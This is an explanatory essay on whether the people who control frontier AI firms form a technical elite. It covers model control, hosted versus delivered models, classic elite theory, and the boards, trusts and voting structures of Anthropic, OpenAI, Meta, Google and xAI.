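# Technical elites and the concentration of power in AI-developing firms

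## Which firms build advanced AI and what they control

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments regulate and buy these systems, but many of the people who understand them best work for the companies. This raises the question of whether the people who build AI can gain power over public decisions, such as whom the police may watch, when an army may use force, and which products a regulator allows onto the market. In a democracy, these decisions belong to voters, legislatures, courts and the officials who answer to them.

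The worry does not depend on AI going wrong. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of AI dangers, count the concentration of power among the "systemic" risks, meaning those that come from the way AI fits into the economy and politics. Such risks, they point out, need no AI system to behave badly. A model that does exactly what its developer wants could still leave that developer with more say over public life than anyone voted for. If that influence lasted, the people behind it would be a technical elite: a small group whose control of a technology gives it lasting influence over decisions that bind everyone else. (Theorists have argued for more than a century about what makes any group an elite.)

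### The leading developers

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time. An AI-developing firm is a company that trains frontier models, as distinct from one that only uses or resells them. In late 2026 the leading ones were these:

- Google, which trains the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, a company whose shares trade publicly. AI sits there next to search, advertising and cloud computing.
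- Anthropic, which trains Claude, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. It is a for-profit company, but as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains to investors, it must balance their financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026.
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It remains private. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.
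- Meta, the publicly traded owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains the Muse models.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, recounts.
- In China, the start-up Moonshot trains the Kimi models, the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba trains Qwen, and Zhipu trains GLM. The games and messaging group Tencent has its own series, Hy.

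Who is ahead depends on the measure. On the website Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into Elo scores, like those used in chess. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Google's models took the top three places in Arena's ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, led by Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 points. Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1488. A few days later, Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, compared model scores and revenue and called the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic, with revenue running at about $81 billion a year, and OpenAI, at about $70 billion.

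The gap between 1st and 22nd place is small. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads another by 39 points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) of their comparisons, or about 56%. But Arena measures what users like, so models with similar scores could still differ greatly at difficult work, such as finding flaws in software.

The firms are also financially linked. As of October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A year later, Microsoft bought shares in Anthropic in a private placement, alongside other buyers including the chipmaker Nvidia and Alphabet, Anthropic's direct competitor, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial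 Power* that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power". As evidence, it said the start-ups that looked ready to disrupt the market in 2023 had either faded or come to depend on backing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

However, investing in an AI firm does not automatically give the investor a say in how it is run. Microsoft's larger stake in OpenAI gives it no right to choose the directors, since the Foundation appoints all of them and can replace them at any time. Anthropic has a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by its strategic business partners.

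### What a developer controls

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the file takes a tiny fraction of the effort of producing it, so a developer that wants to stay in control of the model has to keep the file to itself.

The developer also controls training, including the data the model learns from, the tasks it practises and the behaviour that is rewarded. Much of the model's safety behaviour results from this process, such as which requests it refuses, how it handles questions about explosives or politicians, and what it does when a user's instructions conflict with the developer's. Users can see how the model behaves but have to guess what choices the developer made in training it.

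Providers also set a usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may do with the model. These terms are separate from the model's safety behaviour, so a model may refuse a use that a customer has won the contractual right to, or do something that the contract forbids. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that a provider's terms can determine what research and content are allowed, how long the provider keeps data and when it suspends an account. Marciniak calls this "private governance" because the terms are private in law, yet their effects can resemble rules about access to a public space. On this account, size alone does not make a provider's terms dangerous. The risk to people's rights is greatest where the service matters for economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively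 review them.

The developer also decides when to release a model and who may buy it, though outsiders sometimes influence these decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave its nonprofit a veto over new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

Before a model is released, only insiders and the people they invite can use it. The developer can use it for its own research, and learns what the next generation of models can do before any customer, competitor or official does. Parekh describes people at Anthropic and OpenAI who fear what their own unreleased models can do, and who in that sense "live in the future".

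Two firms can share some of this control. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 under a deal between the two firms. That access includes artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) if an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has built it. The deal also ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

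### Hosted and delivered models

How much control a developer keeps after selling a model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the computers of the developer or its cloud partner. The customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers, while the weights stay on those computers. A delivered model runs on the customer's systems, such as a ministry's servers or a military network with no outside connection, and the developer may be unable to monitor or alter it.

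| | Hosted model | Delivered model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off? | The developer or its cloud partner. The customer can only stop using it. | The customer. The developer usually cannot. |
| Who can change its behaviour? | The developer, overnight if it wishes | Whoever controls the installed copy. The customer can decline an update. |
| Who can see how people use it? | The developer, unless the contract or the technical set-up prevents it | The customer |
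| How can the developer enforce its usage policy? | By blocking requests or suspending the account | By going to court, or by withholding support and newer versions |

Suppose a tax authority builds its fraud checks on a frontier model and then falls out with the developer. If the developer hosts the model, it can cut off the service the same day, rightly or wrongly, and the authority has to argue its case without its fraud checks. If the authority runs its own copy, the checks keep working and the developer has to take legal action to stop them. But the authority gets no new versions, so its copy falls further behind the frontier every month.

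The distinction between hosting a model and delivering it is less clear in practice. Where a cloud partner hosts the model, the partner may also be able to cut off access. A delivered model can carry a licence check that expires, or run only on locked hardware, which gives the developer back some of the control it lost by delivering the model. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot and Zhipu have both done with some of their models, but it cannot undo the release.

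Neither arrangement frees the customer from lock-in, a situation in which changing supplier costs so much that the customer accepts worse terms. Marciniak describes how an organisation fits its data, working routines, security procedures and staff skills to one supplier's products, and after a few years would have to redo all of that to leave. Delivery protects the tax authority against a sudden cut-off, but helps it much less if it wants next year's model from another supplier.

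### Three kinds of power

Power here means the ability to change what others do or can choose. A developer removes a choice when it suspends an account, whereas a regulator that threatens a fine changes behaviour without removing any choices. Much confusion about AI firms and the state comes from treating these two kinds of power as the same.

Formal authority is the legal right to decide. A driving examiner, for example, decides whether a candidate gets a licence, even if the candidate is richer, cleverer or a better driver.

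De facto power comes from money, organisation, knowledge or force, not from legal office. In many workplaces, only one person understands the old accounting software. Even if that person is the most junior employee, the managers plan the end of the financial year around that employee's holidays.

Structural power is the influence a firm has because officials fear the economic or security effects of its decisions, even if the firm does not lobby. For example, a town council will be cautious about raising local business taxes if most of the town's residents work at one factory.

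Governments hold most of the formal authority in dealings with AI firms, and it has effects. OpenAI completed its restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general, and came out of them with a release veto it had not had before. The firms' de facto power rests on what they know and what they can spend. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Structural power is harder to observe because it shows up in what officials decide not to attempt. Evidence of it would be a rule that a government wanted and could lawfully have made, but dropped for fear of the consequences.

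A single act can involve more than one kind of power. When a developer sets a usage policy, it exercises an ordinary legal right over its own product. If a ministry cannot do its work without that product, the policy also gives the developer de facto power over the ministry.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that AI developers could gain power over public decisions has four premises:

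1. Few firms control frontier AI.
2. Few people control those firms.
3. Officials cannot check what the firms tell them.
4. Firms in this position gain bargaining power over the state: they can get favourable terms from a government that also gains from agreement.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, and it matters which one fails.

The claim that few firms control frontier AI would fail if their models had close substitutes. The narrow gap between models in Arena's votes and the practice of publishing weights are evidence against the claim, while the firms' shared investors are evidence for it. Economists' measures of concentration can help settle the question. If the claim is wrong, officials might understand AI no better than before, but they could switch suppliers.

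The claim about people is easier to support, at least on paper. A company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, which looks like a division of control, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Public investors get one of five share classes, a design that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces partly to the founders of Meta and SpaceX. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that neither buying shares nor subscribing changes who decides on safety, access and acceptable uses.

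SpaceX warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Elon Musk would be able to decide shareholder votes and elect the board. Parekh puts Musk's share of the votes at 84%. OpenAI's Foundation names eight directors, including a retired US Army general.

Few people are in control in any of these cases, but they may be generals or trustees rather than engineers, and those who hold the votes may not have the technical knowledge. The premise that few people are in control also matters less to the argument than it seems to, since a company with a million equal shareholders could still drive a hard bargain with a government. The premise adds that the gains would go to an identifiable group of people.

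Officials could check what they are told if they could test models themselves. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company. Governments can also penalize false statements, as securities law already does. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy, and investors rely instead on the threat of lawsuits and prosecution. It is less clear whether a similar threat would work for statements about a model's abilities, since the developer may not fully know them.

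Even if all of that favours the firms, they may gain no bargaining power. A state can tax, prohibit, subpoena, buy from a rival or build its own system. The firms also depend on governments. Anthropic has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and governments have a say over the power lines, building permits and chip exports which that computing requires. The AI Now Institute went further in 2025 and called the industry's power "vastly inflated", partly because it saw no profitable use for the technology even on the horizon. That reason has largely been undercut by Anthropic's positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The institute also called the industry's power "contingent", which has held up better, because a firm with commitments on Anthropic's scale cannot easily give up large customers, and the state is potentially one of the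 largest. However, Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over a military contract showed that a developer may still risk losing such a customer.

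## What makes a group a technical elite

The people who run AI-developing firms are a technical elite only if their control of the technology gives them lasting influence over public decisions. Money, skill and easy access to ministers are not enough. Control alone is not enough either, since surgeons control a technology that many people need to stay alive but do not run the country. Social theorists have asked for more than a century when special knowledge brings this kind of power, and several expected engineers, managers or programmers to end up in charge. Those forecasts mostly failed, and the reasons they failed help in judging whether AI is different.

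### Why minorities rule

Elite theory developed in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries in opposition to the belief that majorities govern. According to American Foreign Relations' *Elitism Classical and new elite theory*, its founders held that majority rule is impossible and that a small minority rules every society. The usual explanation is that a few hundred organised people can agree on a plan and carry it out, while each member of a large, unorganised majority faces them alone.

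Which minority rules depends on what a society needs at the time. Mosca (1939), in *On the Ruling Class*, the English translation of an Italian work of the 1890s, wrote that the nobles of Venice declined once they no longer commanded its galleys. Specialised knowledge can also bring people into the ruling class, but Mosca thought this happened only in advanced civilisations, and that learning mattered less than its practical use to the public or the state. Lawyers did better than scientists because they understood complicated legislation, especially if they could also speak well.

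Groups with valuable knowledge also tend to guard it. The Druids of ancient Gaul knew the Greek alphabet but made their pupils memorise sacred literature, and Mosca suspected that they wanted to keep this learning to themselves. On this theory, a technology as useful as AI should bring new people into the ruling class, though not necessarily in place of the old members, and the newcomers should then try to keep others out.

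In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties*, Michels examined socialist parties and trade unions, where a ruling minority should have been least likely because the members believed in equality. At first the members controlled their delegates closely. Leagues of Italian farm workers required four-fifths of the votes to elect a leader, who could not negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot. But as the work came to require knowledge of law, finance and parliamentary procedure, trained and salaried officials took over from amateurs. The members could no longer understand what these officials did, and had nobody ready to replace them.

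Michels thought a leader's power came mainly from being indispensable, and that leaders used it by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's Chamber of Deputies resigned after falling out with the party's members over the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Bismarck, the chancellor who had united Germany, repeatedly offered his resignation to make Emperor William I give way, which Michels counts as a success. But the threat can fail. In 1890 William's grandson, William II, demanded Bismarck's resignation and got it.

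The American sociologist C. Wright Mills put less weight on knowledge. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he argued that power in the United States belonged to the people at the top of the largest corporations, the executive branch and the armed forces. A physicist would have power only after taking one of those posts. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the group held together because its members shared values, sent their children to elite schools and married into each other's families. They also moved between posts, with business executives joining the cabinet and retired generals going into business.

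The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1958 that proving an elite rules requires looking at decisions on which it and other people wanted different things, and showing that the elite regularly won. Evidence of good connections, such as photographs of AI executives with a president, does not meet that standard. A government dropping a bill after the same executives oppose it comes closer, provided that the bill would otherwise have passed.

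### Engineers, managers and coders

The classic argument that technicians could take over comes from *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), by the American economist Thorstein Veblen. He argued that industry had become a single system of interdependent mines, railways, steelworks and power stations. Only the engineers, a tiny fraction of one per cent of the population, understood this system. The owners knew about prices, and held output down to keep them up. Veblen repeated estimates that engineers with a free hand could raise output by 300 to 1,200 per cent, a range so wide that it amounts to a guess. If the engineers went on strike together, he thought, industry would stop and the owners would lose control.

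Two decades later James Burnham, an American writer who had left the Trotskyist movement, argued that power was passing to managers. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), an article for the magazine Partisan Review, he described owners retreating from production into finance and then into idleness, while managers took de facto control. He predicted that managers and a group of political allies would replace private enterprise and parliaments with a state economy run by boards and bureaus, but both survived in the United States and western Europe.

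Burnham's definition of a manager has held up better than his forecast. As a hostile critic noted in Partisan Review (1942), it covered production managers, superintendents and the heads of government bureaus. It left out chemists, physicists and engineers without executive duties, because they only carry out managers' policies. By this definition, a head of research who decides which model an AI firm will train is a manager, but a scientist who finds a better way to train it is not. The critic objected that managers in turn carry out policies that politicians choose, so by the same reasoning politicians are the ruling class.

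The economist John Kenneth Galbraith defined the group more broadly. *The New Industrial State* (1967) introduced the "technostructure", meaning everyone who contributes specialised knowledge to a large company's decisions, from engineers to lawyers and market researchers. No chief executive knows enough to overrule all of them safely. Galbraith held that power goes to whoever controls what is hardest to obtain or replace, which had once been land, then capital, and was now organised knowledge. He therefore expected shareholders to have little say and companies to pursue growth and their own security. But shareholders kept their formal authority through decades of hardly using it, and in the 1980s investors bought many large American companies against their managers' wishes and then dismissed the managers.

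Programmers are the latest group to be described as a technical elite. In 2021 the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade described a "coding elite" that draws its power from technical control of digital systems and from the work of people who earn little or nothing for it, such as those who label data. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) describes a struggle between this elite and an older one of professionals, scientists and officials. For example, a radiologist's authority rests on training and a licence, but a company that sells software for reading X-rays can claim better accuracy, and the hospital may start to trust the company instead. But judges, journalists and police officers have all resisted the use of algorithms in their work.

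### Four tests

These theorists disagree about who will rise, but their arguments point to four things that a technical elite needs:

1. It controls something that others need. Understanding is not enough, because control means being able to withhold the thing. An engineer who knows everything about a power station, but needs the owner's pass to get in, can withhold only advice.
2. Outsiders cannot easily join or replace it. Long training protects a group, and so does secrecy, as the Druids knew.
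3. Its members can act together. If one engineer in twenty goes on strike, the other nineteen have a busy week.
4. It can turn technical control into wealth or political influence. Burnham's general definition of a ruling class, as summarised in Global Policy Journal's *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later*, has a similar condition: the class must control production and also get a privileged share of what it yields.

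A group that does essential work and acts together can still lose its leverage if others can do that work. In August 1981 about 13,000 US air traffic controllers, whose work every airline needed, went on strike together. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work kept much of the traffic moving.

The tests also help to distinguish a technical elite from other groups that have money or influence. The groups differ in what their influence depends on, and so in what would end it.

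| Group | What its influence rests on | What would end that influence |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid profession | Scarce skills, which bring high pay but little say over public decisions | New entrants, or machines that do the work |
| Technocracy (rule by experts in office) | Public offices that experts hold because of their expertise | Dismissal, or a change in the law |
| Oligarchy (rule by the rich) | Wealth | Loss of the fortune, or laws that limit what money can buy in politics |
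| Technical elite | Control of a technology that others need | A good substitute, or a state that takes over the technology |

One person can belong to several of these groups. A billionaire who controls an AI firm might be an oligarch, a member of a technical elite, or both. The difference matters for policy because a wealth tax would weaken an oligarch but would not change who controls the model weights.

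### Physicists and central bankers

After 1945, nuclear physicists seemed to have everything a technical elite needs. They had built the atomic bomb, few other people could have done so, and politicians wanted their advice. Their lobbying also helped persuade Congress in 1946 to put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army.

But the same law gave the government ownership of the nuclear material and control over the information, so the physicists could withhold little except their labour. They also disagreed with one another. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, while Edward Teller and other physicists wanted one. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and in 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security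 clearance. By Dahl's standard, this is strong evidence against calling the physicists a ruling elite, because their official representatives lost on the question they cared about most.

Central bankers have more influence than the physicists had. Their decisions on interest rates affect mortgages, jobs and government budgets. They are few, most have similar training in economics, and they meet regularly. But their power comes from an office created by law, and plenty of economists outside the central banks could do the job. President Erdoğan dismissed three governors of Turkey's central bank between July 2019 and March 2021. Other governments rarely go that far, partly because they fear how investors would react, so central bankers have some protection beyond what the law provides. Even so, they are technocrats, because they control no technology they could withhold from the government.

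### AI researchers and the people above them

AI researchers are closer to the physicists. Their knowledge is scarce and useful, and they can take some of it with them when they change jobs. But the company holds the weights and the computers, much as the government held the uranium, so researchers who leave lose access to them. Their knowledge is also limited. Farrell and Fourcade point out that even specialists often cannot make sense of systems they designed.

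The barrier that protects AI researchers from competition may not last either, because a researcher is no longer hard to replace once a model can do their work. AI models can already write code better than many engineers, which Farrell and Fourcade still treated as only a claim in 2023.

Cohesion is the test on which AI researchers do worst, because they work for competing firms in rival countries. *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment* (Kabaservice, 2026) suggests that the leaders of the technology industry are not much more united. It compares them with American industrialists of the late nineteenth century, who merged with the old upper class of the East Coast through schools, clubs and marriages, forming an establishment that lasted for generations. Kabaservice calls Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs a governing class but finds that they lack this institutional "glue".

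Social ties among industrial elites took time to form. Amory Houghton Jr., who ran the Corning Glass Works, once lost control of the company to his creditors and lived in fear of debt. His son Alanson went to Harvard, spent winters at the same club as the Morgans and Rockefellers, and became a congressman and then an ambassador. Most leading AI firms are still run by their first generation, so the rivalry between their leaders is weak evidence of how united their successors will be. Firms that compete for customers may also want the same things from a legislature.

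Cohesion is much less of a problem within a single firm, because a company already has a chain of command, whereas a profession has to organise itself before it can act. The firm, rather than its researchers, also holds the model weights. If a technical elite is forming in AI, its members are therefore more likely to be the people who can order a model's release or withdrawal than the people who understand it best. Burnham drew this distinction between managers and technicians, although some people are both. For example, several of the co-founders who together control most of Anthropic's shareholder votes are AI researchers.

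### Why Veblen's engineers never took over

Veblen's engineers never came close to power, and he did not expect them to in the near future. In the book's last chapter, "A Memorandum on a Practicable Soviet of Technicians", he set out to reassure the owners that they had nothing to fear "just yet".

Veblen called the engineers "a scattering lot of fairly contented subalterns". They were loyal to the system that employed them, and the owners could dismiss any who were not. They worked in different companies and industries without a common plan. The public regarded them as over-specialised cranks and preferred to trust business leaders, and many engineers saw themselves in much the same way. Workers in transport, mining and manufacturing belonged to rival unions and had little contact with the engineers.

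Veblen thought that the engineers could halt industry within a few weeks by striking together, but that they could not run it afterwards without the public's consent and the active support of skilled workers. Without both, the strike would cause temporary hardship and change nothing. The engineers would first have needed a long campaign to explain themselves to the public, an alliance with the workforce and a detailed plan for allocating the country's resources, and in 1921 nobody had started on any of these.

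Some of these conditions differ in AI. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for a handful of companies, whereas Veblen's engineers were spread across every industry. In some of those companies, technical people hold the controlling votes, so outside owners cannot dismiss them. The same person can now be both the business leader, whom Veblen's public trusted, and the engineer, whom it distrusted. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model without persuading anyone to strike.

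Other conditions have changed less. A firm that withdraws its model can interrupt a government's work but cannot govern in its place. The firm also depends on workers in chip factories, power stations and construction, who have no particular reason to support it.

The biggest change since Veblen may be in what technicians want. Veblen thought engineers could act for the whole community because they had no commercial interest of their own. AI researchers who own shares in their employer do have one, so they have less reason than Veblen's engineers to overthrow the owners. A technical elite could form through share ownership without a revolution, but it would have a stake in the profit system that Veblen wanted engineers to abolish.

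### Who directs the coders?

Critics of the coding-elite theory doubt that coders are in charge. *How is digitization changing work?*, an essay by a social scientist in the newsletter Computing and Society, disputes Burrell and Fourcade's claim that legitimacy has moved from professionals to a "coder-king". It argues that programmers may play a very small part in deciding what software does. The people who develop it talk to future customers and choose which needs to meet, and the programmers often end up carrying out someone else's idea. Users then decide how to use the result. The essay cites the sociologists Sarah Brayne and Claire Maiers, who found that police officers and staff in neonatal intensive care units did not use digital systems as the designers had intended.

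The essay does not say that owners are in charge, but including them makes the objection stronger. In Veblen's account, owners always made the final decision about what the engineers produced and how much of it. Even Farrell and Fourcade, who write of an elite of coders, say that platform companies' business priorities determine which algorithms the companies use and what those algorithms maximise. A programmer at a social media company who thinks people should spend less time scrolling can propose changes to that end but does not decide whether the company makes them.

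But owners depend on knowledge they lack. An owner can order a model that is both safe and profitable, but has to ask the technicians whether such a model is possible and, later, whether they have built it. At Corning, for example, Amory Houghton refused to hire university-trained scientists or to automate the making of light bulbs. His sons recruited the scientists and developed the automation behind his back, which, by Kabaservice's account, kept the company solvent. Houghton's formal authority was of little use to him when he did not know what was going on in his company.

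Veblen's history supports only part of this reply. Owners who did not understand their engineers distrusted them and kept control themselves, but they chose staff and processes with only partial understanding and ran their companies badly. The resulting waste helped investment bankers, rather than the engineers, take control from them. The bankers partly made up for their own ignorance by hiring consulting engineers to inspect companies before financing them.

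Technicians therefore gain real authority, meaning effective control over a decision, mainly when the owner cannot get an independent second opinion. Good second opinions on frontier AI are hard to find because many of the people qualified to give them work for the developer or one of its few competitors. A government that buys or regulates a model faces the same problem and is further removed from the technical work.

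### Wealth or expertise

This argument about coders and owners would matter less if the power of technology firms came mainly from wealth. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a forum on billionaires such as Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and Mark Zuckerberg, mostly takes this view. In the introduction, Atal describes how founders keep shares with extra votes so that they can raise money from investors without losing control. They can then steer the company toward political goals that bring in no profit, and use their fortunes to capture the state, partly through election spending. On this account, they are oligarchs who made their money from technology, as earlier oligarchs did from oil or railways.

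The forum's abstract lists "technological mastery" alongside personal wealth and monopoly among the things these billionaires use, so it does not rule out expertise. The forum also contains evidence that money has limits. In 2021 Nevada's governor proposed letting technology companies impose their own taxes and set up their own courts if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. The governor soon backed down after an outcry. Praxis, a venture supported by technology investors, tried to buy Greenland, and its founder found that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought".

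Two contributors to the forum, Taggart and Schindler, doubt that the billionaires are independent of the state. They argue that rivalry with China has led the US government to conscript technology firms for national purposes. Apple tried to stay neutral and moved part of its supply chain to India and Vietnam, but the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving it to the United States. Intel, which was struggling in its main markets, embraced a government programme that offered incentives to make chips domestically. Both cases show that a large technology company can end up taking instructions from a government, although neither involves a frontier model, and a state may find it harder to pressure the only supplier of something it needs.

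It is hard to tell whether power in AI comes from wealth or expertise, because a rich owner can hire researchers and researchers with a good model can raise billions. The two explanations make different predictions only when owners and researchers are in conflict. The owner should win by hiring replacements if power comes from wealth, but the researchers should win if it comes from expertise, because the owner cannot replace them in time.

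## Who decides inside an AI company

In law, the shareholders of most companies elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive runs the business, which at an AI-developing firm includes deciding when to release a model. Control over the choice of directors can therefore matter more than a large shareholding, and the leading firms differ in who has that control.

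| Firm | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board. A trust chooses three of its seven members alone and a fourth only with the consent of a board committee. | The chief executive or the board |
| OpenAI | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace | The chief executive, the board, or the Foundation on safety and security grounds |
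| Meta | The board, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls its election. | Zuckerberg |
| Google | The board of Alphabet. Alphabet's two co-founders can decide its election if they vote together. | Google's management or Alphabet's board |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk, the chief executive, who controls the only shares that can vote on it | Musk |

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

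Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to hold the company to its public purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. The trust then had the right to elect four of the seven directors outright, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a pseudonymous author called loops.

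The stock market listing weakened this right. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust now elects three directors on its own. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of the votes for those seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

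To dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the trustees would need four votes if all seven directors voted. They could fill their own three seats with people who agreed, but would still have to win over the seventh director or one of the three whom shareholders elect. If the seventh director sided with Amodei, the trust could not replace that director without the committee. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove a majority of directors. The word "generally" is needed because of the seventh seat, which would decide a close vote.

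The founders' voting majority also has conditions. It is held by a company with seven members, so any four of them can decide how it votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders cannot form a majority, Lichtenberg explains, the votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders, and the special share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. The seven founders hold this voting majority while owning only about a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figures of about 240 million shares per founder and 847 million shares for about 5% of the company.

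The trustees have even less influence over individual models. According to Popular AI, the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a new model was dangerous could advise against releasing it or try to change the directors, but the company might release it before the trust found a candidate. The current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to judge whether a company is behaving responsibly, but would probably have to rely on its staff to tell them what a model can do.

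The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience of large organisations, but neither made a career in AI research.

### OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI

OpenAI's Foundation has stronger rights than Anthropic's trust, since it can replace the whole board and veto a release. But in October 2025 nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. People who approved a release as company directors would be unlikely to veto it as Foundation directors. The veto may not be permanent either. Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement with the company if its structure made it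 hard to get a good price for its shares.

Founders have more control over the other three firms. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to remove them.

At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a little over half of the votes in 2025, through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither had a majority alone, and neither was chief executive. Others can therefore dismiss Google's chief executive, which is not true of Zuckerberg in practice.

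Musk's position is the strongest. Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls those shares. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which overseers of investment funds objected that Musk could lose the job only by voting against himself. According to the letter, he would have this control with only 42% of the equity.

SpaceX and Anthropic are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt them from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, whose consent the trust needs for the seventh seat.

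### Investors and cloud partners

Amazon and Google are among the partners whose Anthropic shares carry no ordinary voting rights. An outside company can still have de facto power over an AI firm if it supplies something the firm cannot operate without, such as computing, which every AI firm needs.

Anthropic rents some of its computing from SpaceX, the owner of its competitor xAI. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026), which estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Musk has no vote at Anthropic, but he could impose that cost on it by having SpaceX end the contract.

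However, canceling the contract would also hurt SpaceX, because it is worth $15 billion a year and the whole of SpaceX, including xAI, had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Musk could credibly threaten to cancel only if SpaceX had another customer ready for the same computers, or if he valued harming a rival more than the rent.

### Power through access

The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that ownership is only one source of power inside a firm. Earlier economists had focused on ownership because contracts never cover every situation, and the owner of a machine decides what happens to it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Rajan and Zingales added access, which they defined as the ability to use, or work with, a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or a person.

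Access to a critical resource is valuable to a worker because of what the worker can learn, although it gives the worker no right to make decisions. Someone who works with the resource every day develops skills that make it more productive. By granting access, the owner therefore helps create a second critical resource, these skills, which belong to the worker and can be withdrawn by quitting.

An AI firm's critical resources are the weights of its unreleased models and the computers that train them. A researcher who has worked with both for two years knows which training methods failed, information that published papers seldom include.

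Rajan and Zingales also explained why an owner might limit access. If many people have it, each is easy to replace and has less reason to specialise. If only a few have it, they specialise more, but losing one does the firm more harm. In their theory, specialised skills may be worth little outside the firm, which limits what workers can demand. This limit is weaker in AI, because competing firms have similar models and computers and will pay for the same skills.

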